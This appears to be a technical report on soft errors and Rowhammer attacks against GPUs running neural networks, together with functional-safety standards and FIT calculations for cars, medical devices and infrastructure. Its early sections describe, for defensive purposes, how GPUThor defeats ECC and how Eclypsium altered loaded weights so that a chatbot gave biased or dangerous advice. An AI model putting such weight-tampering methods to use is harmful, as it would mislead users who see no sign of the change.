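In 2026, two teams working independently used bit flips in GPU memory to gain access to all the memory of the host, the computer that contains the graphics card, and with it full control of the machine (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). Their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is a common default. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Another attack that year, GPUBreach from the Toronto group, took over the host with the IOMMU enabled.

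These results also matter for protecting model weights, because an attacker who controls the host has privileged access and no longer needs to disturb memory cells to attack the weights.

All these attacks produced few bit flips, and turning on ECC was enough to stop them. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the published counts with their own:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | With ECC on |
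|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Stopped |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Stopped |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Stopped |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Stopped |
| GPUThor (2026) | about 73,000 to 378,000 | Not stopped |

The first four counts come from the RTX A6000. GPUThor's range covers that card and three related models, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. GPUThor caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The A5000 had the most flips, five times as many as the A4000. Its count is of the same order of magnitude as that of Blacksmith, an earlier attack that caused about 550,000 flips per gigabyte in DDR4, the main memory in many computers.

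### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

With so many flips, some fell into the same protected word. In the tests without ECC, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places where two bits had flipped within one 16-byte block and two places where three had. SECDED can detect two flipped bits in a word but can't correct them. Three can cause it to correct the word wrongly and report nothing.

The team then turned ECC on. In one day, an attack on one section of the A6000's memory caused 11 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The paper's introduction gives a higher average, about one detected error an hour. Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, so their figure for the A5000,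 one detected error every 20 minutes, is an estimate. The evidence that ECC fails comes from one card, though the flip counts on the others give little reason to think it was unusual.

ECC still detected most of the errors it could not correct. But each detected error stopped every program on the card and left it unusable until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The card also permanently replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare, and NVIDIA treats a card as defective once the spares run out. A 20-minute outage is tolerable for a radiologist's reading aid, but a driverless car has to be fail-operational. An attacker who could trigger such errors in a car could therefore create danger even if ECC detected every one.

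Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host with ECC on. They succeeded even with the IOMMU enabled when they used the silent error, but only with it disabled when they used the detected errors.

They informed NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division in April 2026. NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. A bulletin from OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computing power for research, summarises the new advice:

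- Turn on ECC on every card that supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and check that it really isolates the host's memory.
- Use data-centre products where a higher level of assurance is necessary.
- Monitor corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows.
- Review who shares a GPU with whom, and how well their work is separated.

OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defence and that a new driver alone does not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware. This is a considerable change from 2025, when NVIDIA presented ECC as the remedy.

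The IOMMU protects the host but not the weights of a running network, which are in the GPU's own memory. For the weights, it matters more that ECC is on, that someone reads the error reports and that no stranger can run programs on the card. Silent corruption, however, does not appear in the error reports. OSG writes that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Given what Lin and colleagues achieved with one silent error, it is safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits this route.

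Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack only partially effective and describes attacks of this kind as complex and largely theoretical. That is a fair description of the present, because an attacker who can already run programs on a server often has easier options. It may not remain accurate, since defeating ECC on these cards was also only a possibility in 2025, and the same university group took about a year to demonstrate it.

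### Eclypsium's altered weights

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that a component with enough privileges can alter a model's weights once they are in memory. Operators commonly check a model file before they load it, for instance to confirm that nobody has changed it, but that check will not reveal changes made in memory afterwards. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the difference between the file and the running model an "integrity gap".

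The Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two results the company showed. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Users had no sign that anything had changed.

The difference between the medical example and GPUHammer's matters for safety because a model that gets 99.9% of its answers wrong is obviously broken, while one that works normally but gives one kind of bad advice may stay in use for months. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that Eclypsium's report also describes the possibility of biasing a code-writing model towards insecure code. Two chosen examples show that such changes are possible, but not how reliably an attacker could produce a particular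 wrong answer without spoiling others.

News coverage presented the work as an attack on hardware. CNN's headline, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), is typical. The components at issue are mostly the software and firmware that control the hardware, and the memory itself worked correctly. Memory with stronger ECC would therefore not help against this attack. The useful defences limit who can write to the weights, or check the weights again after loading.

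NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access effectively blocks this route. If so, the risk depends on whether operators have this protection and have switched it on. The spokesperson did not dispute the demonstration, in which NVIDIA took part as a partner, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium says the problem also affects other makers' hardware.

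Both companies have commercial interests here. Eclypsium sells products that protect servers and AI infrastructure, so it benefits if customers worry about this threat. NVIDIA sells the hardware and also announced its own new security platform. The findings have some outside support. 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed them, and that Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

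### Vehicles, medical devices and infrastructure

Rowhammer mainly threatens machines that run other people's programs. The University of Toronto says cloud operators are most at risk, because several customers may share one GPU, and considers home and office users much safer. A car's driving computer normally runs only software that the manufacturer has approved, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. Letting outside developers' apps use the same memory chips as the perception network would largely remove that obstacle.

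Physical access is the more obvious problem for cars and for medical devices that patients take home. But someone alone with a car can already damage the brakes without knowing anything about chips. Injected faults would add to the existing risk mainly where they leave no visible damage, or where tampering with one device reveals secrets that all devices of the same model share.

Medical imaging on a hospital server is the safety-critical use closest to the conditions of the Toronto tests, because the server may well contain a workstation card. If the imaging software has the machine to itself, the attacker faces the same obstacle as in the car. If the hospital rents time on a shared cloud GPU, the attacker may only need to be another customer. The same applies to a utility that forecasts demand or inspects camera images in the cloud. OSG tells its members to deal first with shared systems,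 cards with GDDR6 memory and machines on which users can run any program. A dedicated computer in a control room would meet at most one of these criteria, the GDDR6 memory.

Memory type also limits the risk to some extent. Lin and colleagues caused no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X (a faster variant of GDDR6) or newer GDDR6. This is reassuring for data centres, which usually use HBM, but a better attack might still succeed. Newer data-centre GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so that other customers' work continues.

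These results did not cover LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and many embedded devices, but it isn't immune to Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* cites earlier attacks on LPDDR, including one that used the graphics unit built into an ARM chip, which is much closer to an embedded accelerator than a workstation card is. Those attacks targeted general computing, not safety-critical neural networks. OSG notes that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings, so a manufacturer can't infer the safety of its own board from someone else's test. NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance also covers its systems-on-chip, which combine a processor and an accelerator on one chip, a design common in embedded computers.

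GPUHammer and GPUThor ran on workstation cards, and Eclypsium altered a chatbot on an NVIDIA platform. None of these tests involved a certified vehicle or medical device, so they do not show that an attacker could get past such a product's protections. A lack of reported attacks would not show that these products are safe either. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian because someone altered a weight behaves like a car with an ordinary soft error or a badly trained network. Restarting the car to investigate may load a clean copy of the weights and erase the evidence.

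## What the road-vehicle standard requires, with the calculation

Carmakers have to show that accidental faults in a vehicle's electronics are rare or harmless enough for the vehicle to be acceptably safe. Most use ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011, with a second edition in December 2018. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

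Courts may take ISO 26262 into account, although it is not a law. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that manufacturers in the European Union are liable for defective products even if they did nothing wrong. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the manufacturer proves that it could not have avoided or recognised the defect given the state of technology. ISO 26262 is usually taken to describe that state. In the United States, a manufacturer has a much stronger case if it followed the industry's best practice.

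### From a hazard to an ASIL

The analysis starts with a function of the car, such as automatic emergency braking, and leaves the choice of chips for later. Engineers list the ways in which the function could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. They then give every combination three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
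- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It describes how often the car is in that driving situation, not how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and refers to an average driver.

The sum of the three numbers gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

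Suppose a steering malfunction could pull the car into the oncoming lane of a country road. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars are often on such roads (E4). If the driver has both hands on the wheel and can usually steer back, controllability might be C2, which makes the sum 9 and the level ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can steer back, so the same malfunction gets C3 and ASIL D. For this reason, Schildbach expects most safety goals of highly automated vehicles to get high ASILs. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a camera failure while overtaking on a highway, which may get ASIL C or D. Losing satellite positioning on a mapped route may get a lower level, because the car can still locate itself on the map.

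For each dangerous combination, the engineers then set a safety goal, such as "the car must not leave its lane without a command". Every technical requirement that follows from the goal inherits its ASIL, and a part that serves several goals must meet the strictest of their levels. The same accelerator may therefore need ASIL D in a driverless car and a much lower level in a driver monitor. If two sufficiently independent parts can each fulfil a requirement, engineers may develop them to lower levels.

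*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes an ASIL as the degree of rigour that developers must apply, for instance in testing and documentation, so an ASIL covers more than a failure rate. Software has no FIT target because it does not wear out or fail at random. A programming mistake causes the same error whenever the same conditions recur, so ISO 26262 instead regulates how people write and test software.

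### The three hardware measures

ISO 26262 has three metrics for random hardware failures. They depend on how the car's safety mechanisms, such as ECC or lockstep, handle each fault.

A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself, in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A residual fault does the same in a part that has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism misses it. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that remains after subtracting both kinds:

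SPFM = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total rate of safety-related hardware

Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes it as the percentage of possible single defects that a design can tolerate, weighted by how likely each defect is.

A latent fault does no harm until a second fault occurs, and nobody notices it in the meantime. If an ECC circuit breaks, for example, the memory keeps working, but the next flipped bit goes uncorrected. The latent fault metric (LFM) relates such faults to the part of the failure rate that the first metric leaves over:

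LFM = 1 − latent rate ÷ (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

For ASIL C and D, engineers may allow one power cycle, from switching the system on to switching it off, for finding a latent fault. A self-test every time the car starts can therefore be enough.

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per hour of operation that such failures violate the safety goal. Engineers usually express it in FIT. Schildbach gives the targets in the table's last row, and *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* gives those for latent faults.

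| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

For ASIL B, these targets are recommendations. ASIL A has none.

Whether the percentage or the FIT target is harder to meet depends on the amount of hardware. If the hardware behind an ASIL D goal has a total failure rate of 200 FIT, an SPFM of 99% leaves 2 FIT of dangerous faults, far below the PMHF limit of 10 FIT. At 5,000 FIT, the same SPFM would leave 50 FIT, and the safety mechanisms would have to cover more than 99.8% of the failure rate to get below the limit. A network that needs more hardware therefore needs better error detection to meet the FIT target. These figures ignore pairs of faults, which add a little to the PMHF.

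Texas Instruments (2021) publishes estimates for a real chip, the TCAN1167-Q1, which connects control units to a car's data network. Its total failure rate is 19.31 FIT, of which 19.08 FIT is safety-related, and its PMHF is 3.67 FIT. This gives

SPFM = 1 − 3.67 ÷ 19.08 = about 81%

The chip is well under 10 FIT, yet its SPFM would miss even the ASIL B target, so a rate below 10 FIT is not enough by itself for ASIL D. A carmaker can still use the chip in a function with a higher ASIL, because the targets apply to the whole function and a check elsewhere in the car may catch the chip's errors. Soft errors can matter little in a small chip. In this one, transient faults account for only 1.20 of the 19.31 FIT, while permanent faults in the package account for more than half.

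Under Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018), a safety mechanism counts in all these calculations only if it can control a fault before the fault becomes dangerous. Repeating an inference to check a suspicious result therefore counts only if the second result arrives in time.

The PMHF isn't compulsory either. As the chipmaker Infineon explains, it is one of two ways to show that the remaining risk is low enough. In the other, engineers examine each possible cause of a violation separately.

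### Does a chip have to stay under 10 FIT?

In ISO 26262, 10 FIT is a target for the rate at which a safety goal is violated, but research papers often treat it as a limit for a chip. Li and colleagues write that ASIL D requires the system-on-chip that runs the network to have fewer than 10 FIT of soft errors. Tyagi and colleagues use the same limit for the chipset of a self-driving car. Treating the target as a chip limit makes it too generous in some ways and too strict in others.

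Allowing the chip the full 10 FIT is too generous because the chip shares that target with everything else the function needs, which by definition includes at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, such as a brake or a steering motor. Part 11 of the standard (ISO, 2018) calls the chip "just one of the elements" to which the targets apply. The target also covers more than soft errors, since the standard's random hardware faults include permanent ones, as *HCCA-SAFE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A chip whose soft errors alone came to 9.9 FIT would leave almost nothing for permanent faults.

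The papers' version is too strict because most of them count every changed label as a failure. Calling a parked van a lorry for one frame may not violate any safety goal. Errors that the car detects and handles in time don't count towards the target either. The ground-level estimate of 80 to 120 FIT for Google's TPU is about ten times the ASIL D target, but a proper comparison requires knowing how many of those corruptions would be dangerous in a particular car.

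A chip gets its own limit when the companies divide up the target. Part 5 works through an example of this for a function made of two systems. Part 11 allows companies to derive separate target values for a chip, so that a chipmaker and a carmaker can work independently. Schildbach describes a control unit whose safety manual lists 3 FIT for all its faults, whether or not they would violate a safety goal. That leaves 7 of the 10 FIT in the target for the sensors, wiring and actuators. If a closer analysis showed that only 1 of the 3 FIT could violate the goal, the other parts could have 9 FIT.

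The target also applies to each safety goal separately, so a car with twenty ASIL D goals, all just under the limit, could have nearly 200 FIT of dangerous failures in total, or fewer if the goals share hardware. Schildbach considers the standard's rates too high for the public to accept automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems usually do far better than their targets. A component that skips the normal development process because of its good service record must meet a stricter limit, which for ASIL D is an observed incident rate below 1 FIT.

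### The Ethos-U55 calculation

Tyagi and colleagues applied the 10 FIT limit to Arm's Ethos-U55, the small accelerator whose data path the first section described. It comes in four configurations with 32, 64, 128 or 256 multipliers. Since the accelerator is only part of a chip, they gave it a part of the 10 FIT in proportion to its area. They took Tesla's self-driving chip as their example and estimated that the smallest configuration would occupy 12% of such a chip:

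10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT

To compare this with their simulations, they needed a limit per inference. They assumed that an inference takes 0.3 milliseconds, which is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours:

1.2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶

The accelerator may therefore corrupt one inference in ten million billion. At 0.3 milliseconds each, that many inferences would take about 95,000 years. The same calculation for all four configurations gives:

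| Multipliers | Share of chip area | Share of 10 FIT | Allowed silent corruptions per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12% | 1.2 FIT | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 64 | 14% | 1.4 FIT | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 128 | 17% | 1.7 FIT | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 256 | 27% | 2.7 FIT | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The paper prints the FIT shares as 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.27, which are ten times too low. Its limits per inference follow from the values in the table, except that its limit for 128 multipliers, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, differs slightly.

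The team then flipped single bits in an RTL simulation of the accelerator and let each run finish. They injected more than 2 million faults for each of three networks: CifarNet and ResNet-18, which classify images, and Wav2Letter, which recognises speech. For the image networks, they counted any change in the top label as silent corruption. They used the share of harmful faults and published error rates for flip-flops to calculate how often an inference would go wrong.

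All four configurations missed the ASIL D limit, with rates of at least 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. CifarNet was the least affected network on every configuration and Wav2Letter the most, and the configuration with 32 multipliers had the lowest rates. The paper's introduction puts the rate below 10⁻¹⁶ but still says the accelerator misses ASIL D, so the comparison there is probably a mistake. According to the paper, the accelerator meets the limit for ASIL B and C, which is ten times higher. Tyagi and colleagues could bring it within the ASIL D limit by protecting selected blocks, but this takes considerable extra chip area.

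The true rate is higher than this result because of three assumptions. The team counted only silent corruption, although crashes also use up the FIT budget. It assumed that ECC or parity bits protect all the memory. It also took its flip-flop error rates from tests with alpha particles, which leave out the neutrons that cause most soft errors at ground level. The area share may also be too large, since Arm designed the Ethos-U55 to work beside simple microcontrollers and Tesla's chip is for driving a car. With a smaller share, the accelerator would miss its limit by more.

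Other considerations suggest the calculated rate is too high. The study used 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops for the 16 nm process, or about 6 millionths of a FIT for each flip-flop. Reaching 1.2 FIT at that rate would take about 200,000 flip-flops, even if every flip produced a wrong answer, and most don't. The array Jonckers and colleagues simulated has 64 multipliers and only 4,648 flip-flops. The Ethos-U55 contains much more than its array, and voltage pulses in its logic add to the rate, but the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about the absolute figures. The comparisons between blocks are more reliable, because an error in the raw rate would affect all blocks alike.

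Those comparisons also cast doubt on allocating FIT by area, a convention that Tyagi and colleagues took from earlier research, not from ISO 26262. The unit that controls the order of the calculations was the most vulnerable block, although it is about as large as the unit that applies the activation functions, which masked many errors. The controller that fetches data from external memory is twice as large as the weight decoder but about equally vulnerable, because it is seldom active. An accelerator with a lot of sensitive control logic may need a larger share of the FIT than its area would give it, or better protection.

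### What Part 11 adds for chips

ISO wrote most of ISO 26262 with complete control systems in mind. Part 11, added in 2018, gives non-binding guidance on applying the standard to semiconductors, so chipmakers may meet the requirements in other ways. Part 11 has chapters on digital and analogue circuits, reconfigurable chips, multi-core processors and sensors, but none on neural-network accelerators, so engineers have to treat accelerators as ordinary digital circuits.

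Its method is to divide a chip into ever smaller parts, spread the failure rate over them, and work out which failures the safety mechanisms detect. How far to divide depends on the mechanism. If two processors run in lockstep, the comparison catches almost any difference, so engineers can treat the processor as a single unit. If a software test checks the processor instead, they need more detail, because the test finds some failures better than others. Suppose bits stuck at one value cause 80% of a certain failure and short circuits cause the other 20%. A test that finds 90% of the stuck bits and none of the short circuits then has a coverage of

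0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If engineers do not know how the failure rate divides, they may spread it evenly or rely on expert judgement, but they should then check how much the result depends on that choice. The fault-injection results in the earlier sections could replace some of this guesswork. Part 11 has a chapter on fault injection.

Chipmakers often don't know which car their product will end up in, so they can develop it as a "safety element out of context", based on written assumptions about its use. The carmaker must later check that they hold. One of Part 11's examples is a memory whose ECC corrects single errors and reports them to the processor. The chipmaker assumes that software will respond to the reports, but the carmaker leaves that software out to save computing time, so the safety analysis no longer applies. Conversely, a converter for sensor signals may have no checks of its own,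 but a consistency check in the car's software can catch its errors and improve its score.

The same approach works for designs licensed from other companies, such as Arm's Ethos-U55. The company that integrates a design must make sure it supports the safety concept. If the supplier provides no safety information, the integrator may have to add a second, different design as a safeguard.

### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

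A camera facing the low sun may miss a pedestrian even though its hardware has no fault. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this, because it deals with departures from the intended behaviour. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", does. ISO first issued it as a preliminary specification and made it a full standard in 2022. For sensors, *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* assigns defective internal components to ISO 26262 and limitations caused by the surroundings to ISO 21448.

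The standard that applies to a neural network's error depends on whether training produced bad weights or a hardware fault corrupted good ones. If training produced weights that make the network confuse cyclists with lampposts, the chip is working as designed and the problem falls under ISO 21448. If a particle flips a bit in a weight and causes the same confusion, the problem falls under ISO 26262. ECC can repair the flipped bit, but the badly trained network needs better data or a second sensor.

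In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) It covers both of these cases, since it deals with inadequate outputs of an AI component as well as mistakes in its development and random hardware errors. It adds requirements for trained models that neither of the older standards spells out, for example on the choice and quality of training data, the argument that a model is safe enough, and monitoring the model after the car is on the road.

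ISO 26262 is under revision. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed AI among the subjects that needed an update and predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027. According to ISO, national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft of Part 5, which contains the hardware measures, on 14 October 2026. A vote on ISO's draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, began the same day. Part 11 is further behind; the comment period for ISO's working draft closed in March 2026. The 2018 edition and its targets remain in force until the new edition appears.

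### Do random-fault rates matter if the network itself makes mistakes?

One objection to these calculations is that neural networks make far more mistakes on healthy hardware than soft errors could cause. A network that mislabels one image in a thousand and processes thirty images a second makes 108 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million led to a dangerous situation, the rate would be 108,000 FIT, more than 10,000 times the ASIL D target. Whether the accelerator adds 1 FIT or 10 would hardly matter in comparison.

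The objection is right that the hardware measures leave out how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO states in Part 5 that the standard does not address this "nominal performance". The usual way of counting silent corruption leaves it out too. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) counts only images that the network classifies correctly without the fault and wrongly with it. A network that gets 40% of its images wrong can therefore have a very low rate of silent corruption. Similarly, advertising an accelerator as "ASIL D" gives buyers no information about how well a system that uses it will recognise pedestrians.

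The rate of hardware faults still matters. Geissler and colleagues argue that certification needs both protection against hardware faults and a network that copes with unfamiliar input, and that neither can replace the other. Engineers can find many of a network's ordinary mistakes by testing it, and can design the rest of the car around them, for instance by relying more on radar if the camera network is weak at night. But a hardware fault can make the network fail on easy images that it passed in every test. A flipped bit in a stored weight also remains as the car moves, whereas an ordinary mistake often disappears within a few metres.

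The objection is much stronger as an argument about priorities. Once the hardware is within its share of the target, the money for another tenfold improvement would probably save more lives if the manufacturer spent it on the neural network or a second sensor. This applies only to hardware that is already protected, because an accelerator without ECC in a hot engine compartment may be far from meeting its target.

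The two kinds of failure also differ in how well engineers can measure them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which calls for testing AI on input unlike its training data, lists approximate failure rates for the safety levels of several industries. For ASIL D it gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. Engineers can check such a rate for soft errors within days in a neutron beam, but no comparable test exists for rare traffic situations. To show with 95% confidence that a network causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of driving without one. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take ten months. Schildbach calls such brute-force testing unworkable and points out that, strictly speaking, nobody may change the system during the test, so every update would restart the count.

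## What is required in medicine and infrastructure, and against tampering

ISO 26262 adapts an older and more general standard, IEC 61508, to cars. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published that standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Railways, process plants and machine builders have their own adaptations. A manufacturer can use IEC 61508 directly if its product has no such adaptation or is sold to several industries.

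### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A safety function is a single protective task, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. How the standard limits failures depends on how often the function has to act. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, puts the dividing line at once a year. The standard limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or act at least that often, and the chance of failure when needed for functions that act less often.

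| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | The same in FIT | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The ASIL D target of 10 FIT therefore lies on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Like an ASIL, a SIL also determines how strictly people must design, test and document the function.

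Reliability calculations largely ignored soft errors until the 2010 edition mentioned them, according to Analog Devices' *soft errors hard facts*, a blog post from the chipmaker. In a chip with a lot of memory, soft errors can be more than a thousand times as frequent as permanent faults, so the old calculations could miss nearly all the failures. Engineers without better data can use the standard's default of 1,000 FIT per megabit. The first TPU's 24 MiB on-chip buffer holds about 200 megabits, which gives

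1,000 × 200 = 200,000 FIT

or one flipped bit every seven months. The default is probably pessimistic for a recent chip. Per bit, it is about 160 times the rate that Tyagi and colleagues used for flip-flops in a 16 nm process, although memory cells and flip-flops are not strictly comparable.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a system's own checks detect. If every flip in that buffer were dangerous, the checks would need 99.95% coverage to reduce 200,000 FIT to 100, the upper limit of SIL 3. The standard's tables of common checks only go up to 99%, so a manufacturer who claims more needs separate evidence. Most flips in a network's data do no harm, which lowers the coverage needed, but the manufacturer has to show this too, for instance by fault injection.

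The standard also limits the SIL a design can reach without spare hardware. Under one of its two routes, a complex chip working alone can reach SIL 3 only if at least 99% of its failures are either safe or detected, and SIL 4 requires a second channel that can do the same job.

### Neural networks under IEC 61508

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of the standard does not permit AI, but its text is somewhat less absolute. It marks AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The bigger obstacle is a list of properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen discusses four that a neural network can hardly satisfy. Engineers can't check that the network's specification is correct, because it is only implicit in the training data. They can't review its code for design faults as they would an ordinary program's. The network isn't simple enough to understand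 and verify completely, and it may behave unexpectedly if the training data was incomplete.

Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays. They considered software less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, and worried that its faults might stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those objections. The precedent suggests that standards can eventually accommodate a distrusted technology, but the controllers had an advantage over neural networks because each program had a written specification.

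The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects a third edition in early 2027, and until then the 2010 edition remains current. The vote on the final draft of Part 2, which covers hardware, ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new Part 2 adds requirements for diagnostic functions and for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several channels at once, and the material on semiconductors moves to a separate Part 2-1. The new software part has an annex with guidance on what IEC calls "data driven systems". In this standard the term has traditionally meant software that engineers configure with tables of data, such as the track layout of a station, so the annex won't necessarily help with machine learning.

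In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a separate technical report on AI, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components into three classes: those that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods to cover what the standards can't, and those for which no known methods are sufficient.

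ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists three uses that Part 1 covers:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that guards a system controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions

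The series also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. The series was unfinished in 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

### How medical standards manage risk

Medical standards have no counterpart to the SIL table. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks it will accept, lists the device's hazards, and estimates the risk of each. It then reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference, starting with a safer design, then adding protective measures such as alarms, and relying on warnings and training only for what remains. If a risk is still too high, the manufacturer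 may weigh it against the medical benefit. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting reports and revising its estimates.

This calculation uses the probability of harm to a patient, which can be much lower than the probability of a fault. Suppose the same accelerator, with 100 FIT of silent corruption, is used in a reading aid for mammograms and in a ventilator. A radiologist who also examines the images may catch the reading aid's error, while a wrong ventilator setting can injure the patient within minutes. The manufacturer might therefore accept 100 FIT in the reading aid but not in the ventilator.

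IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, also requires equipment to remain safe when any single fault occurs, such as the failure of one protective measure. Applying this rule doesn't require an estimate of how often a specific fault occurs. A ventilator whose controller can crash therefore needs something else to raise an alarm, even if crashes are rare.

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes. A failure can't injure anyone in class A, could cause a minor injury in class B, and could cause a serious injury or death in class C. When choosing the class, the manufacturer assumes a 100% probability that the software will fail, because nobody can credibly estimate the rate of programming mistakes. A safeguard outside the software can lower the class. The standard also requires manufacturers to consider hardware failures, which would include a flipped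 bit, as a cause of unpredictable software behaviour.

Unlike a numerical target, this approach takes account of who is at risk and what they gain. However, two manufacturers can set different limits for similar devices, and a hospital has no single figure for comparing them.

### A death after two flipped bits

One example of this approach is a 2017 case involving a subcutaneous implantable defibrillator (S-ICD), a device under the skin that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and ends it with a shock. The case did not involve a neural network. Implants have their own standards instead of IEC 60601-1, but ISO 14971 applies to them.

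Boston Scientific (2017) reported in a letter to doctors that radiation in the environment had corrupted the memory of one patient's implanted defibrillator (an S-ICD). The device repeatedly delivered an abnormal amount of energy, much as it does when doctors induce an abnormal heart rhythm for testing, and could no longer detect or treat a real arrhythmia. This contributed to the patient's death in May 2017. The patient had not had radiotherapy or any other obvious exposure to radiation.

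The company's engineers reproduced the behaviour by changing two particular neighbouring bits, and found no other cause. The device had mechanisms to detect and correct memory errors, but these bits were in an area that the software keeps changing during normal operation. A check that compares memory with a fixed reference can't protect such an area. Weights are easier to protect this way because they stay the same throughout inference.

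Boston Scientific put the probability of this corruption at about 1 in 300,000 over five years. Five years have 43,800 hours, so the failure rate is

1 ÷ 300,000 ÷ 43,800 × 1,000,000,000 = about 0.08 FIT

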